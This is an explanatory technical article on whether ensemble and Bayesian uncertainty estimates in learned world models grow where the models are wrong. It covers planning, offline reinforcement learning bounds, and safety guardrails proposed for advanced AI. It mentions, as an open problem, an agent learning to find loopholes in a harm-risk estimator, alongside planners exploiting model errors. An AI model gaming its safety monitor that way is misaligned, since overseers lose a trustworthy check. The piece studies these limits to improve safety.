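# Does ensemble and Bayesian uncertainty grow where learned world models are wrong?

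## Learned world models and their uncertainty estimates

A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens after an action. It takes the current state of an environment and a candidate action, and it outputs the next state and often a reward, a number that scores the outcome. For a robot arm the state might be a list of joint angles and speeds. Where the robot has only a camera, the model usually predicts in a learned internal representation of the images, and researchers call it a latent world model. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write the general case as

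$$(\hat s_{t+1}, \hat r_{t+1}) = f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time $t$, hats mark predictions, and $\theta$ is the network's weights, which training adjusts to make the predictions fit recorded experience. A program can predict many steps ahead by feeding each predicted state back in as the next input. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. Model error is the difference between what the model predicts and what the environment does.

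Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, distinguish three uses of a world model. A planner can query the model while the robot is running to compare candidate plans. Engineers can train a policy (a rule that maps states to actions) on rollouts generated by the model, then run the policy without the model. They can also use the model to test and rank existing policies.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, an algorithm that plans with a learned world model. At every time step, PETS samples candidate action sequences, uses the model to predict the total reward of each, and samples new candidates close to the ones that scored well. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, and PETS then searches again from the robot's new state. On half-cheetah,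 a simulated two-legged runner, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two algorithms that learn from reward without a world model.

### Why a planner finds the model's errors

Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle that its sensors cannot currently see. The robot's internal state no longer includes the obstacle's position, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner picks it. A small delay in execution then leaves too little time to stop. The prediction error matters because it made a bad path look good and the planner picks paths that look good, whereas an error about a path the robot never took would have done no harm.

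A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimated value will tend to overestimate that plan's value. Suppose it compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest of the 1,000 errors is about 3.2 points on average, so the chosen plan will look about 3.2 points better than it is. With 10,000 plans, the figure is about 3.9. Real errors are not independent and real plans differ in value, so the size of the bias will differ in practice, but the planner will still tend to overestimate the plan it chooses.

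Researchers call this model exploitation. Training a policy on imagined rollouts doesn't avoid it. Zidan and colleagues note that long rollouts can drift away from the true environment, and the policy then learns to exploit the drift. One defence is to attach an uncertainty to each prediction and steer the search away from plans where it is large. This requires an uncertainty estimate that rises where the model is wrong, and there are several ways to compute one that might.

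### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task, each starting from different random weights and usually seeing the data in a different order. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) report that five members is the common choice, with diminishing returns beyond that. Chua and colleagues also used five. They trained each member on its own dataset, drawn with replacement from the $N$ recorded transitions until it also had $N$, which on average leaves out a little more than a third of the originals.

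For each quantity it predicts, a member outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. Training minimises the following loss, summed over the recorded transitions, where $x$ is the state and action and $y$ is the outcome:

$$\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{\sigma^2(x)} + \log \sigma^2(x)$$

A larger variance lowers the first term and raises the second, so the loss is lowest when the variance matches the average squared error near $x$. If the floor is bumpy, the predicted variance roughly matches the variation the bumps cause. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the environment itself, which more data does not remove. Where there are no data, the loss does not constrain $\sigma^2$, and Chua and colleagues warn that it takes arbitrary values. A single network's variance therefore does not reliably indicate that an input is unfamiliar.

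Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model would reduce it. An ensemble estimates it by disagreement, the spread of the members' means at one input. For $M$ members with average mean $\bar\mu$, the total predictive variance splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

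In a hypothetical example, five ensemble members predict how many centimetres a delivery robot travels after it brakes, and all their training data come from dry floors.

| Member | Dry floor: mean | Dry floor: variance | Oily floor: mean | Oily floor: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 8 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 9 | 60 | 12 |
| 3 | 41 | 10 | 50 | 8 |
| 4 | 42 | 9 | 70 | 11 |
| 5 | 43 | 9 | 40 | 9 |

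On the dry floor, the average of the variances is 9 and the variance of the means is 2. The total variance is 11, mostly from noise, which gives a standard deviation of 3.3 cm. On the oily floor, the average of the variances is 10, but the variance of the means is 200. The total variance is 210, nearly all from disagreement between the models, which gives a standard deviation of 14.5 cm, so a cautious planner would slow the robot down.

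Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split is a modelling convention. The same variability can count as either kind, depending on the model class and its inputs. If the robot cannot sense oil and its data mix dry and oily floors, the difference between the floors looks like noise, but the model can learn that difference if the robot has an oil sensor.

PETS sends 20 simulated copies of the robot through the five ensemble members and averages the rewards, so a low prediction from one member lowers a plan's score but doesn't rule the plan out. In Chua and colleagues' comparison, ensembles of networks that output variances gave the best control on every task but the simplest, and a single network without variances gave the worst. This is good evidence that ensembles help with control, but weaker evidence that the spread of their predictions is large where the errors are, since averaging five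 predictions can improve a plan even when the spread is unrelated to the errors.

### Bayesian neural networks and their approximations

A Bayesian neural network replaces the single best set of weights with a probability distribution over weights. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, which states how plausible each setting $w$ is before any data. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior given the data $D$:

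$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w)$$

Settings of $w$ that explain the data well gain probability, and the others lose it. To predict, one draws samples of $w$ from the posterior, runs the network once with each, and puts the resulting means and variances into the same formula as before, with samples in place of ensemble members. If many settings fit the data but predict different things at some new input, the sampled predictions spread out there.

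Nobody can compute the posterior exactly except for the simplest networks, so in practice "Bayesian neural network" refers to any of several quite different approximations.

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, commonly an independent Gaussian for each weight, and trains the means and widths of those Gaussians to match the posterior as closely as possible. This doubles the number of parameters. Monte Carlo dropout adds no parameters. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at prediction time, runs the same input through the network many times, and uses the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and fits a Gaussian around its weights, wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it is steep. Engineers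 often apply it to the last layer only, which works on a finished network but ignores uncertainty in the features that the earlier layers compute.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the reference method, but it requires a lot of computation. It simulates a particle moving through the space of possible weights so that, in the long run, the positions it visits are samples from the true posterior. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, studies that ran it at full scale found that the approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from it.

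The posterior of a large network has many separate regions of weights that fit the data well. One explanation for the weakness of low-compute methods such as variational inference and dropout is that they usually stay inside one region, so they miss the differences between regions and understate epistemic uncertainty. The members of a deep ensemble are trained independently and end up in different regions. This is probably why deep ensembles, which began as a non-Bayesian shortcut, have beaten the approximate Bayesian methods in several independent benchmarks, though the advantage narrows once each member's confidence is calibrated. Some researchers now treat an ensemble as a rough form of Bayesian averaging.

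### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process skips the weights and puts the prior on the predicted function directly. Its main ingredient is a kernel $k(x,x')$, which states how strongly the outputs at two inputs should resemble each other, usually less the further apart they are. Given training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and observation noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the uncertainty about the function at a new input $x$ has an exact formula:

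$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_x$$

The vector $k_x$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and each training input, and the matrix $K$ holds those between the training inputs themselves. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is how much the data reduce it. With one noise-free training point and the common kernel $k(x,x')=e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, the variance is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.98 at a distance of 2, compared with a prior variance of 1. The formula doesn't include the measured outcomes, so once the kernel is fixed, the uncertainty depends on where the training inputs lie and not on how accurate the predictions are.

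Chua and colleagues found Gaussian processes hard to beat on small problems. On cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, one Gaussian process method slightly outperformed PETS. But the computation it needs grows with the cube of the amount of data, so they could not use it on their larger tasks. The usual kernels also assume smooth change, and change is not smooth when a robot's foot hits the ground.

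### Safety proposals that rely on agreement

Trusting these estimates when they are wrong can break a laboratory robot's arm. Several proposals for controlling powerful AI systems would depend much more heavily on the same kind of estimate.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model describes the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The world model may be a single model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. They acknowledge that many learning methods are "prone to being confidently incorrect in novel situations". In theory, they argue, Bayesian inference over whole world models solves this,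 because models that disagree remain in the distribution wherever the data don't settle the question. Exact inference is infeasible, so in practice this solution depends on approximations.

They also show how uncertainty about the model affects a safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a plan verified as safe for $n$ steps under the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, this bound is about 90%. The value of $\epsilon$ has to come from the uncertainty estimate.

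*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the worst-case reasoning by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the correct member may lose. If it instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, its estimate is at least as high as the correct member's.

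In the mathematical version the members are theories $\tau_i$, and the guardrail consults only a plausible set $I^\alpha$. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. For a context and action $x$ and the true theory $\tau^*$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau_i)$$

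This holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory. The true theory must therefore be among the candidates from the start.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a toy problem in which an agent chooses among ten actions, one of 1,024 possible rules determines the rewards, and too high a reward ends the episode in an explosion. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With an $\alpha$ near 1, it blocked few actions and the agent died often. The true rule is always among the candidates in this problem, whereas a neural ensemble may not contain any model close to the truth. Bengio and colleagues also list as an open problem that an agent could learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator, which would be another case of model exploitation.

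*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a related design, a "Scientist AI" with a Bayesian world model, which would reject another system's action if the estimated probability of harm crossed a threshold. It could also reject questions whose premise it rates as almost impossible, because its estimates conditional on such a premise mean little. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) continues this work, arguing that such a predictor would be safe and discussing objections.

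The British research agency ARIA funds a programme that relies less on agreement between learned models. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) planned a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI agent against a mathematical model of its surroundings, which human experts would audit. Under a new thesis in May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme moved £18 million from machine learning to verification tools and made cybersecurity its initial focus. The new thesis still calls for a framework that handles both Bayesian uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty, in which there is a set of possibilities but no probabilities for them.

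A worst-case guardrail that runs on learned models allows an action if none of the plausible models predicts harm. How well this check protects against harm depends on whether the models fail separately. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard engineering calculation: two redundant components that each fail once in 100 cases will fail together once in 10,000, if their failures are independent. If both fail on the same cases, the second component adds no protection.

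Suppose the delivery robot actually slides 70 cm on the oily floor. If lack of data makes the ensemble members' predictions spread out, as in the table, one member predicts 70 cm, and a planner that uses the worst prediction keeps the robot farther from walls. But all five members learned from dry floors and might all apply dry-floor friction to the oily one. They would then predict slides of 39 to 43 cm, the variance of their means would be 2, the same as on the dry floor, and the planner would let the robot drive to 50 cm from a wall before braking.

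## What it means for uncertainty to track model error

Researchers use "calibrated" for different properties. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati, 2026) calls an ensemble calibrated if its stated variances match its squared errors on average. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) calls a world model calibrated if its error stays below a fixed multiple of its stated uncertainty at every input. Because the first definition concerns only averages, an ensemble can meet it while badly underestimating some of its errors. One such error can be enough to violate the second definition, and may also be enough to crash a robot.

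### Four properties and how to measure them

The easiest property to test is detection, meaning that uncertainty is larger on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly drawn unfamiliar input has larger uncertainty than a randomly drawn familiar one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUROC does not take the model's errors into account, and unfamiliar inputs do not always produce larger errors. A model that has learned how momentum works may predict well at speeds absent from its training data, and a network that is too small for its task may predict badly even on the most common training inputs.

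Ranking means that larger uncertainty goes with larger error. Spearman's rank correlation measures it by sorting $N$ test inputs once by uncertainty and once by error. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of input $i$, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, can give a different result. In one test on images of clothing, *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) reports that one uncertainty measure had a Pearson correlation of 0.497 with error and another had 0.353, although the second ranked the errors better.

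Papers also disagree about Spearman's correlation. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) treats it as a standard measure of ranking. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) advises against it because it was unstable on small test sets and close to zero on large ones. Part of the difficulty is that any single error is partly random. If the noise is the same everywhere, a perfect uncertainty estimate is also the same everywhere, so it can't rank anything. The 2024 paper prefers a metric called AUSE. To compute it, one discards test cases in order of uncertainty, most uncertain first, and tracks the average error of the rest, then does the same in order of actual error, largest first. AUSE is the area between the two curves, so lower is better.

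Scale means that the uncertainty has the same size as the error. One measure is coverage, the share of true outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. If the errors are Gaussian, an interval of one standard deviation either side of the prediction should cover 68% of outcomes. Another is the ratio of the root mean square error to the average spread, which should be about 1. Tolloso and colleagues use a finer version. They sort the test cases into $B$ groups by predicted variance and compare each group's mean predicted variance $\mathrm{MV}_b$ with its mean squared error $\mathrm{MSE}_b$:

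$$\mathrm{ENCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\mathrm{MV}_b-\mathrm{MSE}_b|}{\mathrm{MV}_b}$$

A group whose variance is too large adds less than 1 to the sum, so an ENCE above 1 can only come from overconfidence.

An upper bound is a number $u(x)$ that the error at $x$ never exceeds, whatever $x$ is. Ganguly and colleagues allow a small probability $\delta$ that the whole set of bounds fails. With $f$ for the true dynamics, $\mu$ for the model's prediction and $\sigma$ for its stated uncertainty, they assume that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

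$$|f(x)-\mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ at once}$$

A test can refute an upper bound but cannot establish one, because the bound also covers inputs that nobody has tested.

None of the other three properties implies an upper bound. Suppose engineers train the delivery robot's model on three dry floors and then measure the error of its predicted stopping distance on six floors. The table compares those errors with four hypothetical uncertainty estimates, all in centimetres.

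| Floor | Error | Detects | Ranks | Right scale | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry concrete (familiar) | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 15 | 40 |
| Dry tile (familiar) | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 15 | 40 |
| Dry wood (familiar) | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 15 | 40 |
| Wet tile | 10 | 9 | 1 | 15 | 40 |
| Gravel | 20 | 8 | 2 | 15 | 40 |
| Oily concrete | 30 | 7 | 3 | 15 | 40 |

The estimate that detects has an AUROC of 1, but it is too small on all three unfamiliar floors, especially the oily one. The estimate that ranks has a Spearman correlation of 1, but every error is ten times larger than the estimate. The estimate with the right scale covers four of the six errors (67%), and its value is almost exactly the root mean square error of 15.4 cm. A planner that left a 15 cm margin would still hit the wall on gravel and on oil. Only the constant estimate of 40 cm is an upper bound, although it neither detects nor ranks anything.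 It would keep the robot safe, but would require a 40 cm margin even on floors where 3 cm would be enough.

In real ensembles, uncertainty can also become better at ranking errors while becoming worse at estimating their size. Tolloso and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks to predict the energies of arrangements of atoms. In one experiment, the training data came from the lower-energy half of each molecular system's arrangements, and the test data came from arrangements above the 55th percentile. Compared with a test on familiar energies, ranking improved, but the calibration error grew about fourfold for networks trained from scratch and about sevenfold for networks first trained on less accurate but more plentiful data. Rescaling the uncertainties to fit the errors on familiar data did not fix the calibration.

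That result matters for anyone who hopes to get an upper bound by recalibrating. Ganguly and colleagues point to recalibration as an option for neural networks, but it corrects only the average size of the uncertainty, on data like those used for the correction. The difference between an average and a bound grows with the length of the plan. If each of 100 steps has a correct 95% interval and the errors are independent, the probability that all 100 outcomes fall inside their intervals is only 0.6%. To raise that probability to 95% with Gaussian errors, the intervals would have to extend about 3.5 standard deviations on each side.

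### What disagreement proves

Disagreement is attractive because a planner can compute it without knowing the right answer. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out exactly how it relates to error. Let the members predict $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_M$ at some input, let $\bar\mu$ be their mean, and let $y$ be the truth. For one member,

$$(\mu_m-y)^2 = (\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2 + 2(\mu_m-\bar\mu)(\bar\mu-y) + (\bar\mu-y)^2$$

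Now average over the members. The middle term vanishes, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. This leaves the ambiguity decomposition ("ambiguity" is their word for the variance of the members' predictions):

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-y)^2}_{\text{members' average squared error}} = \underbrace{(\bar\mu-y)^2}_{\text{squared error of the mean}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{variance of the members}}$$

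Suppose the truth is 10 and five ensemble members predict 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0. Their variance is 0.004, the squared error of their mean is 36, and their average squared error is 36.004. If they instead predict 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, their variance is 8, which is 2,000 times as large, but their mean is exactly right.

Since squared errors are never negative, the members' average squared error is at least as large as their variance. Disagreement therefore proves that some member is wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because the decomposition puts no limit on the error of the mean. Krogh and Vedelsby warned that low ambiguity need not mean low error, and that strongly biased networks will compute very similar functions and so agree even on inputs outside the training set.

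This did little harm for their purpose, which was to choose which examples to label next. They tested the method on five networks learning a square wave. Each time, they drew 800 random inputs and added the one with the most disagreement to the training set. The networks learned considerably better than they did from randomly chosen examples. A method for choosing data needs disagreement to indicate errors, and if it misses some, learning takes longer. A safety check has to infer accuracy from agreement, which the decomposition does not support.

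### The premises of worst-case planning

Planning against the worst ensemble member may not require agreement to imply accuracy in general. Let $V(\pi)$ be the true value of a plan $\pi$ and $V_m(\pi)$ the value that member $m$ predicts. The argument for planning this way is as follows.

1. The planner chooses the plan $\hat\pi$ for which the lowest prediction, $\min_m V_m(\hat\pi)$, is highest. Call this lowest prediction the promised value.
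2. For $\hat\pi$, at least one member predicts a value no higher than the true one.
3. So $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as promised: $V(\hat\pi) \ge \min_m V_m(\hat\pi)$.

The conclusion holds because the lowest prediction can't be higher than the prediction of the member in premise 2. Premise 1 isn't needed for that step, but it makes the promise useful, because it ensures that the promised value of $\hat\pi$ is at least $\min_m V_m(\pi)$ for any other plan $\pi$. So if every member rates a good plan highly, the planner will find a plan at least as good as the lowest of those ratings.

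Premise 2 concerns only overestimates. If the true value is 10, the five members that predict values near 4.0 are all wrong by about 6 points, but the premise holds because the plan turns out better than any of them predicted. If the true value is −2, their disagreement and the squared error of their mean are the same, but the premise fails because they all overrate the plan. The premise can also fail when disagreement is large, as when members predict 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 for a plan worth 3.

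The premise also concerns only the plan that the planner chooses. In this example there are three plans and two members:

| Plan | True value | Member 1 | Member 2 | Lowest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 60 | 40 | 75 | 40 |
| Ramp | 50 | 90 | 35 | 35 |
| Shortcut | 20 | 30 | 38 | 30 |

Both members are wrong about every plan, and both overrate the shortcut. But the planner still chooses the corridor, which does better than the predicted 40. The shared error about the shortcut is harmless here because it is too small to change the planner's choice. If the members had predicted 45 and 50 for the shortcut, the planner would have chosen it and got 20 instead of at least 45. A search through thousands of plans is much more likely to come across a plan that is overrated enough to be chosen.

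Premise 2 is about values, so disagreement about states may not help satisfy it. Suppose a robot's planned route leads through a closed glass door that no ensemble member represents. The members' predictions of where the robot will end up on the far side might differ by a metre, and every member would still overrate the plan. Conversely, a member that models the route poorly may underrate the plan for a bad reason, which is enough to satisfy the premise.

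Theorists usually make the stronger assumption, as Bengio and colleagues do, that the true environment is among the models. Premise 2 then holds for every plan, since the true model's prediction is the true value. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that collects its most probable world models until they hold a fixed share of the posterior, say 95%, and maximises the lowest value that any of them predicts. When it is too pessimistic about its own options, it can hand the decision to a mentor. They prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even if the designers cannot describe the event. The agent's models can include every environment that a computer program can approximate, which makes the assumption mild but the agent impossible to compute.

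Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, assume only that the true model belongs to a chosen class. They first find the model in the class that fits the data best, then keep every model whose predictions are close to that one's, on average over the recorded data. The models in this set can differ enormously away from the data, and the planner scores each policy by the lowest value that any of them predicts. An ensemble, by contrast, contains only the five or so models that training happened to reach. Their proof uses pessimism only once, to show that the chosen policy is no worse than its lowest predicted value, which is again premise 2.

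The chosen plan deserves this attention because the data helped to choose it. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the shortfall of a learned policy into three parts. The first comes from imperfect optimisation. The second, called intrinsic uncertainty, comes from errors along the best policy's path and cannot be eliminated, because the data may not cover that path. The third, called spurious correlation, comes from errors along the chosen policy's own path and is the selection effect behind model exploitation. A penalty for uncertainty removes this third part if the penalty is a valid upper bound on the error. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a valid penalty as one that, with high probability, is at least as large as the error in the estimated value for all states and actions.

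### The error bounds in MOPO and MOReL

Two algorithms from 2020 brought this reasoning to neural ensembles. Both learn a policy from a fixed set of recordings, with no chance to correct the world model by trying things out. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model may be wrong. They call a function $u$ an admissible error estimator if

$$d\big(\hat T(s,a),\,T(s,a)\big) \le u(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

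Here $\hat T$ and $T$ are the model's and the environment's probability distributions over the next state, and $d$ is a distance between them. The policy trains inside the model with the reward $r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ converts an error about the next state into a loss of reward. If $u$ is admissible, any policy's total penalized reward in the model is no higher than its true total reward. Yu and colleagues also prove that the learned policy's true total reward is at least that of any other policy $\pi$ minus $2\lambda$ times the total of $u$ along $\pi$'s path in the model.

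Premise 2 requires much less than an admissible estimator, which limits errors in both directions at every state and action. Even the proof of the lower bound for a given policy only requires $u$ to be large enough on the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model.

The theoretical penalty is also severe. If rewards are at most 1, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%, and $d$ is total variation (a distance between probability distributions), then $\lambda$ is 99. An error bound of 0.01 would then cancel nearly all of the maximum reward for a step.

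Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not have a true admissible estimator. They set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any member outputs and leave $\lambda$ for the user to tune. This $u$ doesn't measure disagreement, so the penalty is small where members make very different predictions but each is confident. Chua and colleagues' warning about arbitrary variances away from the data applies here too. MOPO still scored higher than MBPO, the algorithm it modifies, on 11 of 12 standard datasets. On the twelfth, from a simulated one-legged hopper, it scored 24 against MBPO's 56. These scores show that the penalty usually leads to better policies, but a penalty can do that without bounding the model's error.

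*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaces the gradual penalty with a sharp cutoff. A test labels a state-action pair "known" only if the model's error there, in total variation, is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. All other pairs are "unknown", including any where the model is accurate but there is no guarantee. When a rollout reaches an unknown pair, it moves to a state called HALT and stays there, receiving a large negative reward at every step.

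Given such a test, they prove that a policy's value in the pessimistic model exceeds its true value by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

plus a term for errors about the starting state. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, no policy can be worth more than 100. An $\alpha$ of 0.001 then allows an overestimate of 19.8. An $\alpha$ of 0.01 allows 198, so the guarantee is empty.

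The version they ran uses four networks and calls an input known if no two members' predictions differ by more than a tuned threshold. If two predictions differ by more than the threshold, at least one must be wrong by more than half of it, so every input labeled "unknown" has a real model error. The theorem, however, requires a guarantee for inputs labeled "known", and that label shows only that the members agree.

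Kidambi and colleagues checked the argument's conclusion directly. On four simulated walking and running tasks, they tracked each policy's value in the pessimistic model and in the real environment during training, and the value in the model never substantially exceeded the real one. Without the border, performance on three of the tasks could collapse after a few hundred training steps. The conclusion therefore held on these tasks, for one kind of dataset, with a test that had no guarantee.

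Something like premise 2 may explain such successes. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, describe a safe learning algorithm, CRABS, whose theory requires a region of predicted next states that always contains the true one. They call obtaining such a region a challenging open question and instead use the few points that the ensemble members predict. The true next state will almost never be one of those points, but their safety check uses only the least safe point, so it works whenever some member predicts a next state at least as dangerous as the real one. CRABS had no safety violations during training on four balancing tasks, while the four algorithms they compared it with had many. Those tasks have only two to four state variables, and CRABS starts from a policy known to be safe and expands outwards from states it has visited, so its models never have to extrapolate far.

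## When Bayesian uncertainty widens away from the data

The spread among functions in a Bayesian posterior at a new input depends on which functions had probability under the prior. A prior over a network's weights is also a prior over functions, because each setting of the weights computes one function. Two priors can fit the same recordings equally well but give very different uncertainty a short distance from the recorded inputs.

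### A spread that stops growing

A Gaussian process makes its prior over functions explicit through the kernel. The kernel in the earlier example, $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, is the squared-exponential kernel with a prior variance and a length scale of 1, so outputs at inputs more than about three units apart are almost unrelated. If the only data are one noiseless value $y$ at $x=0$, the prediction and its variance are

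$$\mu(x) = y\,e^{-x^2/2}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = 1 - e^{-x^2}$$

The variance rises from 0.63 at $x=1$ to 0.9999 at $x=3$. An observation at 0 gives almost no information about the function at 3, so the variance there nearly equals its prior value, which it can never exceed.

The error can keep growing with distance from the data after the standard deviation levels off. If the true function is $f(x)=x$, the observed value is 0 and the Gaussian process predicts 0 everywhere. At $x=1$ the error is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.8. At $x=10$ the error is 10 and the standard deviation is only 1. The standard deviation ranks these errors correctly because both increase with distance, but it understates the error by more as $x$ moves away from the data.

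### When the spread bounds the error

There is a condition under which this kind of uncertainty does bound the error. Every kernel defines a space of functions. The space contains all finite sums of kernel bumps, $f(x)=\sum_i a_i k(x,c_i)$, along with certain limits of such sums. Each function in it has a norm, given for the finite sums by

$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_i\sum_j a_i a_j\, k(c_i,c_j)$$

A single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. Functions that are tall or change quickly compared with the length scale have large norms.

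A formula in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) explains why the norm matters. Without noise, the posterior variance at $x$ equals the largest squared error that any function with a norm of at most 1 could produce there, given the best possible weighting of the observations. If the true function has a norm of at most $B$, its error can be $B$ times as large:

$$|f(x)-\mu(x)| \le B\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

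This has the same form as the bound that Ganguly and colleagues assume for world models, with $B$ in place of their $\beta$. Suppose the true function is a bump of height 3 centred at $x=3$. The observation at 0 is then 0.033, and the process predicts almost exactly 0 at the top of the bump, so the error there is just under 3. The standard deviation there is just under 1, so the bound barely holds with $B=3$. A planner that assumed $B=1$ would allow for only a third of the error.

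Noisy observations require a larger multiplier. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved a bound of this kind, but for 50 observations and a 10% chance of failure their formula gives a multiplier above 250 in all but trivial cases. A stated uncertainty of 1 cm would become a bound of 2.5 metres. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, tightened it by using the inputs that were actually observed:

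$$\beta = B + R\sqrt{\log\det(K+\bar\lambda I) - 2\log\delta}$$

Here $R$ limits the size of the noise, $K$ is the kernel matrix of the training inputs, $\bar\lambda$ is the larger of 1 and the process's assumed noise variance, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. In their simulations with 50 observations, $\beta$ was 4.2 for $\delta=0.1$ and 4.9 for $\delta=0.0001$. They drew 50 test functions and 10,000 random datasets for each function, and every function stayed inside its bounds on every dataset.

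One can also justify the uncertainty by assuming that the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Then, with 95% probability, the errors at any 1,000 inputs chosen in advance are all within 4.5 standard deviations. But Srinivas and colleagues point out that functions drawn this way are rougher than those in the kernel's space and have an infinite norm with probability 1. So neither guarantee implies the other.

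Both depend on the kernel. If engineers pick a length scale shorter than the true one, the norm-based bound still holds, because the function space for a short length scale contains the space for a longer one. If they pick one that is too long, the bound can fail. When Fiedler and colleagues generated functions with a length scale of 0.2 and modelled them with 0.5, 12 of the 50 functions left their bounds more often than $\delta=0.001$ allows. They also derived a bound that accounts for a wrong kernel. It held in every repetition, but its average width was about 95, for functions whose values never exceeded 4. For some functions, no value of $B$ is large enough. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems* (2021) recounts that the squared-exponential kernel's space contains no non-zero polynomials, not even constants. The space therefore excludes the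 straight line in the first example.

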